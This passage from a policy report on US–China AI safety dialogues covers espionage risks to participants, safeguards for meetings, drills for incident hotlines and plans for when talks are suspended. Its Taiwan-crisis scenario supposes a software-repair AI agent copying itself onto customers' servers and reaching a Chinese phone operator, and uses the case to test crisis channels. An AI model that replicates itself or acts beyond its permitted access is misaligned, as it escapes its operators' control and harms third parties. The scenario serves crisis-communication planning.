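The June 2026 bulletin came from the security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The agencies describe a routine much like Yeo's. Officers of Chinese military intelligence pose online as staff of consultancies, recruitment firms or think tanks. They ask applicants for a trial report on a subject such as China's foreign relations, then tell them the client needs more privileged information. The officers usually move the conversation to an encrypted app and pay from a few hundred to several thousand dollars per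 report, often from the account of someone the applicant has never met. The agencies name academics and think-tank employees among the targets. China's embassy in London called the allegation "entirely fabricated", according to Reuters' *Five Eyes security alliance warns of Chinese espionage threat* (2026).

Intelligence services can also pay for useful research without asking anyone to steal a document. In September 2026 Britain's security service, MI5, accused the China General Technology Research Institute of funding research for China's Ministry of State Security. *MI5 Warns Over 100 Academics Helped China's Espionage Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that more than 100 academics with links to Britain had contributed to such projects, some of which were on AI. MI5 said some of the academics may not have known who was paying. No court has yet examined the accusation.

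The public evidence on Chinese influence through friendly experts is weaker. Intelligence Online's *L'offensive européenne de la Chine via les "think-tanks" et sociétés savantes* (2026) accuses Beijing of using a network of pseudo-institutes and academic ties to spread its messages in Europe. The Independent's *Universities and politicians briefed on China and Russia spy threat* (2026) reports that in February 2026 MI5 told the heads of more than 70 universities how foreign states try to influence research and teaching. These are accusations and warnings, and even criminal charges can be dropped. Arab News' *Britain's MI5 spy service warns lawmakers of Chinese spy risk* reports that British prosecutors dropped a case against two men accused of spying on members of parliament for China, saying the government had not provided enough evidence that China was a threat to national security.

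Most of the recruitment in these cases ran through job sites, paid lectures and research contracts, and ending AI safety dialogues would leave those routes open. But a dialogue gives a recruiter a list of people who understand advanced AI and regularly brief officials, so participants should expect approaches after the meeting as well as during it.

### Risks for Chinese participants

Chinese experts face risks from their own government as well as from foreign recruiters. China's revised Counter-Espionage Law, in effect since July 2023, covers state secrets and other documents and data related to national security and interests, which it does not define. So a Chinese researcher who shows an American an unpublished test result cannot be sure that the authorities will regard it as harmless.

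Ordinary conversations can be dangerous too. In February 2022 police in Beijing detained Dong Yuyu, an editor at the state newspaper Guangming Daily, while he was having lunch with a Japanese diplomat. In November 2024 a court sentenced him to seven years in prison for espionage. His family say that he is innocent and that the verdict treated the Japanese diplomats he met as agents of a spy organisation.

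Foreign intelligence services try to recruit Chinese citizens. In May 2025 the CIA published two Mandarin videos encouraging Chinese officials to contact it. In August 2023 China's Ministry of State Security accused the CIA of recruiting a Chinese defence worker who was studying in Italy. The ministry said that an American embassy official had befriended him over dinners and outings, then offered him money and help with emigration. This is one side's accusation, but a Chinese scientist who has read it may be wary of a friendly dinner invitation.

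Private talks over dinner helped make the nuclear and AI dialogues more candid, so this wariness makes candor harder to achieve. American participants can reduce the risk by sending invitations through the Chinese host and requesting documents only through that host. They should never ask a Chinese colleague to keep a conversation from her employer. If she wants to bring someone along, they should accept without asking why.

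### What over-protection costs: the China Initiative

In November 2018 the US Justice Department started the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets for China's benefit. FBI Director Christopher Wray told Congress in April 2021 that the bureau had about 2,000 open economic espionage cases linked to the Chinese government. The campaign won some convictions in clear cases of espionage and technology theft, according to Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022).

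The China Initiative had a poor record with academics. In nearly three years, it brought twelve prosecutions of people at academic institutions and won four convictions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump's anti-spy 'China Initiative' is unraveling* (2021). The government presented no evidence of economic espionage in any of those four cases, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021).

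A December 2021 analysis by MIT Technology Review, cited in The Daily Northwestern (2025), found that the Justice Department had prosecuted at least 150 defendants in 77 cases under its China Initiative. About 75% of the cases had not led to a conviction, though some may still have been open, so the share that failed could be lower. By then the department had shifted its attention from espionage to "research integrity", which often meant checking whether scientists applying for American grants had disclosed Chinese funding or positions.

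Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, and Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee was acquitted, but their careers had already suffered serious damage, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Harvard chemist Charles Lieber did lie to investigators about his ties to China and fail to report income from a Chinese university. But Emily Weinstein of CSET argued that prosecutors should not lump such cases together with espionage. In February 2022 the Justice Department dropped the name "China Initiative" and returned to the campaign's original emphasis on espionage and trade secrets, according to ASEE Prism (2022).

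The China Project's *U.S. drops 'China Initiative' case against MIT professor* reports that nearly 90% of the initiative's defendants were of Chinese heritage, and that in one survey over 40% of Chinese scientists in the United States felt that the government profiled them by race. AI safety contact depends heavily on scientists who speak both languages and have worked in both countries. If they stay away to protect themselves, the dialogues will depend on even fewer people.

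One problem is that when spies are rare, even a fairly accurate check can flag mostly innocent people. Suppose 1,000 researchers take part in exchanges and five of them secretly work for an intelligence service. A check that catches four of the five but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else will flag about 54 people, of whom 50 are innocent. A flag is a good reason to ask someone a few questions, but far too weak to justify a prosecution.

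Fear of accusation can also stop a channel from working even when no one is prosecuted. In 1960, during the American presidential campaign, several American scientists withdrew from the Pugwash conference in Moscow because "they might be attacked at home", and the organisers had to postpone it until after the election. Sachse, in *Patronage Impossible* (2020), concludes that the scientists were afraid of other Americans calling them communist sympathisers, not of the KGB's observers.

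### What governments learn from talking

Contact also gives a government information about its rival. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials argued in July 2026 that AI talks would serve national security even if they produced nothing else. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said Washington can learn from talks where China is going with AI and what its "successes and failures" are. She added that a government that refuses to talk gives up a way to understand the other side's vulnerabilities.

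The nuclear dialogue supports her view, since the Americans learned a good deal from even small disclosures by Chinese missile officers. AI differs in that American testers can already study China's open models without meeting anyone. Talks would add information that testers can't get from the models, such as how a Chinese company tests a model before release and which ministry hears about a failure. Beijing would learn similar things about the United States, but it can already read much of this in congressional hearings and the American press. Washington would therefore probably gain more than it gives away, provided its engineers keep to agreed subjects.

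Chu's argument could also reinforce Beijing's existing suspicion. She spoke of learning how to "exploit" Chinese vulnerabilities, and a Chinese security official could quote her as proof that American delegates are collecting intelligence. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise, according to a September 2026 column in Jewish World Review.

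A government can keep most of the benefit without confirming this suspicion by asking willing participants afterwards what they heard, as both sides already do. It should not give them a list of things to find out. An expert with such a list is collecting intelligence, whatever his title, and the Chinese colleagues who talked to him could go to prison for it.

### Six safeguards

Organisers should first sort topics by sensitivity, because this determines who needs to attend and how much protection the meeting needs. Shared terminology can be discussed with almost anyone, but discussing unpublished failures requires a smaller group and the company's permission. For some subjects, the two sides can work through the same scenario separately and compare only their conclusions. Sorting fails if the list isn't updated as fast as the technology changes. For example, discussing how to test a model's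 hacking skills was much less sensitive before the new models of April 2026.

The two sides should then agree in writing on what they will never discuss. For security, the list would include model weights, working methods for defeating safeguards, dangerous details about weapons, and weaknesses in particular networks. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings in July 2026, would also keep export controls, open-source policy and access to American models out of the official talks, so that the exchange stays technical and modest. Such lists tend to fail when people relax late in the evening, or when one delegation treats every interesting question as forbidden. Either chair should be able to stop a discussion without giving a reason, since the reason might reveal something sensitive.

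Next, each side screens and briefs its own participants. Screeners should ask everyone the same questions about their employer, funding and access to secrets, whatever their family background. The briefing can use real cases such as Yeo's to show what an approach looks like. Screening will miss a well-prepared officer, especially in the other delegation. Pavlichenko was officially a translator, and the Western scientists could not have chosen a different one for the Soviet side. It is safer to assume that somebody in the room reports to an intelligence service and to limit what people say accordingly.

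Hosts should disclose who pays for the dialogue, including the original source behind any intermediary. MI5 advised British universities to trace funding in this way. A funder can still cause problems after being disclosed. It was public knowledge that the industrialist Cyrus Eaton had paid for early Pugwash meetings, but his public friendship with Khrushchev embarrassed the American scientists so much that they distanced themselves from him in 1960. A dialogue with several funders can drop one more easily.

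Participants should report suspicious contacts to a named security officer at their own institution within a few days. Suspicious contacts include offers of payment for a private report, requests to move to an encrypted app, and questions about who in government reads their work. The China Initiative shows how this safeguard can fail. People who think a late or incomplete report could lead to a criminal charge will say nothing. Institutions should promise not to treat honest mistakes as misconduct, and they need the government's agreement because they can't rule out prosecution on their own.

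Finally, the organisers should publish what they can, such as agendas, participants' names, definitions and test methods. Publication shows critics that the meeting was not a conspiracy, and nobody needs to steal a method that is already public. Pugwash settled on being "private, but not secret", which let participants speak freely without hiding that they had met. Openness also has risks, as the Soviet press campaign of 1957 showed, and participants' names may have to stay private if publishing them would endanger someone.

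The table gives signs that a safeguard is no longer working. Each has innocent explanations too.

| Safeguard | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Sorting topics | Nobody has revised the list since the last major model release |
| Forbidden subjects | A delegate repeats a question in private after the chair has stopped it |
| Screening and briefing | A delegate cannot discuss his supposed field, or the checks fall mostly on one ethnic group |
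| Disclosing funding | A partner cannot name the original source, or a stranger's account pays the fee |
| Reporting contacts | A busy dialogue produces no reports for years |
| Publishing | One side's press cites a joint text in support of a policy that the text does not mention |

Organisers should decide before the first meeting how they will respond to such a sign. They could replace a delegate, drop a topic or return a donation, and still hold the next meeting. They should also keep a short record of what each session covered, so that if police later arrest a participant, the hosts can show what he could have learned there. The record may not save the dialogue, just as careful conduct did not save the nuclear laboratories' exchange, but officials who want to keep the other channels open could show it to their critics.

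## Rehearsing the channels and judging whether they work

A channel can stop working without anyone suspending it. The official who answers the telephone may move to another ministry, and if her successor never learns what the line is for, calls may eventually go unanswered. Dominioni (2023), in *Operationalizing a Directory of Points of Contact for Cyber Confidence-Building Measures*, studied ten directories that governments use to find each other's contacts on subjects such as cybercrime and arms control. The people who worked with them complained most often about out-of-date details. Some contacts did not respond for long periods, some left without passing on what they knew, and some were too junior to get anything done.

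A warning usually passes through several people, so this decay can be fast. Suppose it needs a duty officer, a ministry specialist and a company engineer, and each has a one-in-three chance of changing jobs in any year. After one year, the chance that all three are still in place is (2/3)³, or about 30%. After twenty-eight months, the gap between the first two official AI meetings, it is about 6%. New staff can do the job if someone briefs them, but people easily forget to do this when a channel is never used.

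Some directories received updated contact details from unknown email addresses. A rival or a criminal could use such a message to put an impostor on a crisis line. Dominioni recommends checking each change with the country's foreign ministry or another relevant authority.

### Keeping a line in use

The easiest way to check that a channel works is to send a test message. In June 2024, a few weeks after the United Nations opened a global directory of cyber contacts, its disarmament office emailed everyone listed and asked them to confirm receipt within 24 hours. A simulated crisis followed in March 2025, and that July the member states called for regular tests and simulations, according to Dominioni (2026), in *Confidence-building measures*.

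A delay of a day is too long when an AI agent can copy itself in minutes. An American and a Chinese incident desk should test their line at least monthly, at hours the other side does not expect, including nights and holidays. Some tests should include a question that only an engineer can answer, and a few each year should require the desk to find someone who can make a decision. Every test needs a clear label, because a tired officer in a tense week could mistake a simulated escape for a real one.

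Both governments would have to agree to such tests. Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the September arrangements have no means of enforcement or verification. The UN talks suggest how to win agreement. Early proposals for simulations got little support, but states later accepted them as a way to keep an agreed directory working. The United States and China had both hesitated over the directory itself. They may likewise accept drills more readily as part of the incident channel's operating rules than in a separate agreement.

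Exercises test whether an expert's knowledge reaches the person who decides. At a simulation in Geneva in May 2026, the UN's computing centre divided participants into technical and leadership groups and gave them a crisis in which malicious activity was hard to tell from legitimate behaviour (UNICC, 2026). Washington and Beijing could run such an exercise in parallel, each working through the same script at home and using the real line only for messages to the other side. They could then compare how long each answer took without revealing how they reached it.

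The habit of talking that Kelly and colleagues recommend also requires regular small exchanges, which teach staff more than tests do about what the other side means. These exchanges could cover minor incidents, corrections to old reports and questions about how to translate a word.

Practice does not give officials permission to respond, however. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) explains that Chinese officials below the top leadership have little authority to respond in a crisis and could face charges of foreign influence if they dealt directly with another government. They therefore wait for the leaders to settle on a response, which can take days. Even a message that is acknowledged may not be acted on. When a Chinese vessel seized an American underwater drone in 2016, the crew acknowledged radio messages asking for the drone's return and then ignored them.

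### CATALINK: several paths for one message

CATALINK, a proposed last-resort link between leaders of nuclear states, has three parts, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The CATALINK Brief* (2026). A leader would type on the Puck, a simple device that can send a text within minutes. The Broker would choose the message's path. One possible path is a permanently active mesh network, in which stations relay messages to one another over several radio frequencies, so a message could still get through if one station or frequency failed.

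CATALINK's designers want governments to trust the system without trusting one another. Each state would build its own devices from a public design, using parts from suppliers it chooses. Before two leaders could communicate, their representatives would meet to exchange encryption keys, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *About CATALINK*. The system would supplement existing hotlines. The Nautilus Institute (2020) published an early description that stressed "radical simplicity". Swiss and German funding runs through 2027, but CATALINK is still a design that no state has adopted.

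CATALINK would protect against cut cables, jamming and faked voices, but not against a refusal to answer. Because its devices share a design, one flaw could cause all of them to fail. The institute plans to reduce that risk by using mathematical proofs and inviting outsiders to attack the system.

An AI incident line could still borrow two of its ideas. A desk could automatically send the same text over several networks, without waiting to find out which one works. It could also digitally sign each warning with keys exchanged in advance. Anyone, including a professor, could then carry the text, because the receiving desk could check the signature without trusting the carrier. The two sides would need to exchange spare keys while they are still meeting, since a suspension might prevent the next exchange.

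### A plan for a suspension

Each government should decide before a crisis who will take over a suspended channel's work. The table gives one possible division.

| Job | Usual channel | Substitute | Limit of the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Urgent warning** | Incident channel | Embassies; engineers may relay the official text | Embassy staff cannot answer technical questions |
| **Explaining intentions** | Defence and foreign ministries | Ambassadors, then retired officers in Track 2 | Retired officers cannot commit anyone |
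| **Exchanging technical methods** | Testing bodies | University groups using published tests | No unpublished results |
| **Preparing agreements** | Official AI dialogue | Track 2 drafting groups | Nobody can accept a draft until officials return |

Rival states should never stop confirming receipt of warnings, correcting earlier ones, answering test messages and sending new contact names. These tasks take minutes and concede nothing in the dispute. Logogram would place the channel in civilian agencies because military ones may be more sensitive to political shocks. On the Chinese side, it suggests pairing the foreign ministry with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which could pass a warning to technical staff without first sending it up the political chain. Those staff would need written permission to reply, given the fears that Freeman and McFarland describe.

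Unofficial groups also need permission in advance, because a Chinese professor who asks for it in the middle of a crisis will probably be refused or get no answer. That permission should cover holding meetings already planned, comparing published tests, revising glossaries and relaying an official warning word for word. The groups should ask again before they float an offer for their government or discuss an unpublished accident. They can also prepare for the officials' return. Before the May 2026 summit, Kelly and Beall (*Ahead of Beijing*) looked in Shanghai and Beijing for common ground on loss of control over AI.

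The plan should set a restart date, perhaps ninety days after the suspension, when technical staff will meet unless a leader decides otherwise. A date alone is weak protection, since the American academy's six-month suspension of 1980 lasted five years. Staff should begin by sending a test message and updating contact lists, then review any incidents during the freeze, and ministers can join after that.

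There is also some reason to have a draft agreement ready, because Freeman and McFarland find that China has routinely negotiated about crisis communications after a crisis. The Taiwan Strait confrontation of 1996 led to talks on a presidential telephone link, which the United States and China announced in 1998, and the tensions of 2020 led to a working group on crisis communications. Freeman and McFarland also propose a nonpartisan American coordinator who would stay in place when administrations change. That person could keep the restart plan.

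### Should the exemptions be public?

Governments could announce that some channels will stay open whatever happens. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, wants AI safety talks kept separate from the economic contest so that neither side can use them as bargaining chips. A public promise would make closing a channel more embarrassing. It would also protect a duty officer who answers, because he could show that his leaders had told him to.

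But a rival also learns from an announcement what the other side would miss most, as Washington missed the climate talks in 2022. An announcement could also feed the Chinese suspicion that dependable channels embolden the Americans. Freeman and McFarland suggest low-profile official meetings, like those the two governments kept up from the 1950s until Henry Kissinger's visit in 1971. Those talks may have been little more than shouting matches, but they continued even though President Eisenhower, by some counts, threatened China with nuclear weapons eight times in those years.

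Keeping an exemption secret also has a drawback, because an officer who has never heard of it cannot rely on it. A reasonable compromise is to announce that the channel exists and put the exemption in the operating instructions at both desks, in dull technical language. This advice rests on a few historical examples, since no two comparable channels, one publicly exempt and the other quietly exempt, have gone through the same crisis.

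### An escaped agent during a Taiwan crisis

Suppose that Chinese warships surround Taiwan one winter and Beijing has suspended defence talks with Washington. The AI incident channel is still open, but the Chinese duty officer needs approval to reply. At eight on Friday evening in Washington, nine on Saturday morning in Beijing, an American company finds that an agent it uses to repair customers' software has been copying itself onto the customers' servers.

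By hour 1, the engineers have cancelled the passwords they know about and traced copies to a mobile phone operator in Fujian, the Chinese province opposite Taiwan. At hour 2, the American government sends a written warning over the incident channel, and others try their own contacts. At hour 3, the operator's staff discover an intrusion from American servers. Security officials in Beijing have to consider whether the United States is preparing to cut phone service before a battle.

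| Channel | First used | Reaches someone who can decide | Point of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Hour 2 | Hour 9 | The duty officer lacks permission to reply |
| US embassy | Hour 2 | Hour 14 | The foreign ministry waits for the leaders |
| Computer emergency teams | Hour 2 | Hour 48, on Monday morning | The email joins a weekend queue of routine reports |
| Company engineers | Hour 2 | Never | A Chinese developer understands the warning but has no power over the operator |
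| Defence telephone link | Hour 4 | Hour 52 at the earliest | The link needs 48 hours' notice, and Beijing may refuse the call |
| Track 2 | Hour 5 | Hour 6, but only an official who can make enquiries | The professor cannot prove that the message is genuine |
| Presidents' hotline | Hour 6 | Perhaps days later | China's leader will not speak until he has settled his position |

Most of these delays are guesses, but the embassy's twelve hours match how long China's foreign ministry took to answer the US ambassador after the 2001 aircraft collision, according to Freeman and McFarland. The defence link's notice period comes from Logogram.

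The professor's message prompts the official who hears of it at hour 6 to ask the incident desk whether anything has arrived, and he learns that a warning has been waiting for four hours. By hour 9 he has approval to reply. Engineers from both countries join the line, the operator blocks the agent's addresses at hour 10, and by hour 12 its staff have found and stopped the last copy. Unofficial (Track 2) contacts played a similar role in 2020, when they told the Pentagon about Chinese fears of an American attack.

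The American warning arrived an hour before the operator found the intrusion, but nobody in Beijing acknowledged it until six hours afterwards. An immediate acknowledgment would have shown Chinese officials that Washington had reported the agent before anyone in Fujian noticed it. Such an early warning is fairly good evidence of an accident, since an attacker would normally want surprise, though a careful one might send a warning as cover. If the company had waited ninety minutes longer to tell its government, the warning would have arrived after the discovery and looked like an excuse.

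### Four measures

Desks should measure the time from when engineers notice a problem to when the message reaches someone who can decide, so that the total includes delays at home. They should report the slowest time alongside the usual one, because an average can be far from both. If nine drills take twenty minutes each and the tenth takes twelve hours, the average is ninety minutes. Desks should also include unannounced drills.

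The share of test messages answered is easy to count, but a small number of tests can make an unreliable line look reliable. A line that fails one time in five still has a 7% chance of passing twelve monthly tests in a row. An automatic reply would also produce a 100% answer rate, even if nobody read the messages. Counting replies from tense weeks separately would help, because calm months reveal little about whether leaders will allow a reply in a crisis.

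Overlap shows how far several dialogues depend on the same people and money. If groups of 12 and 20 share three members, the overlap is a quarter of the smaller group. Even when few members are shared, the dialogues can depend on one ministry that approves both delegations, or on one donor behind two foundations. High overlap can be harmless if the shared members only pass news between groups that could continue without them.

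The last measure is how many of the four jobs have a second route that people have tested. A score of one that includes urgent warning is better than a score of three that leaves it out. The count should exclude any second route that needs the same person's approval as the first.

Someone has to keep these records. Dominioni found that the offices maintaining directories often had no data on whether members used them.

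### When to mend a channel instead of adding one

Late in the UN cyber talks, several delegations, including France, New Zealand and South Korea, urged states to carry out the eight measures they had already agreed. They warned that a longer list of unused measures could weaken the existing ones, as Dominioni reports.

This is a practical danger for AI channels because staff are scarce. Suppose one team at a single desk answers 90% of messages. If managers split the team between two desks and each desk answers only 60%, the chance that at least one answers falls to 84%, even if the desks fail independently. The second desk helps only if each desk still answers more than about 68%. Shared causes of failure, which the earlier probability model describes, raise that threshold.

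Failed tests show what to repair. In the Taiwan scenario, the incident channel was delayed by seven hours because an officer lacked permission to reply. A second line to the same office would have had the same delay, but adding one sentence to his instructions could have prevented most of it. A new channel is better when the existing one can't be fixed, for example when leaders close every military line in each crisis but a civilian agency could take the call.
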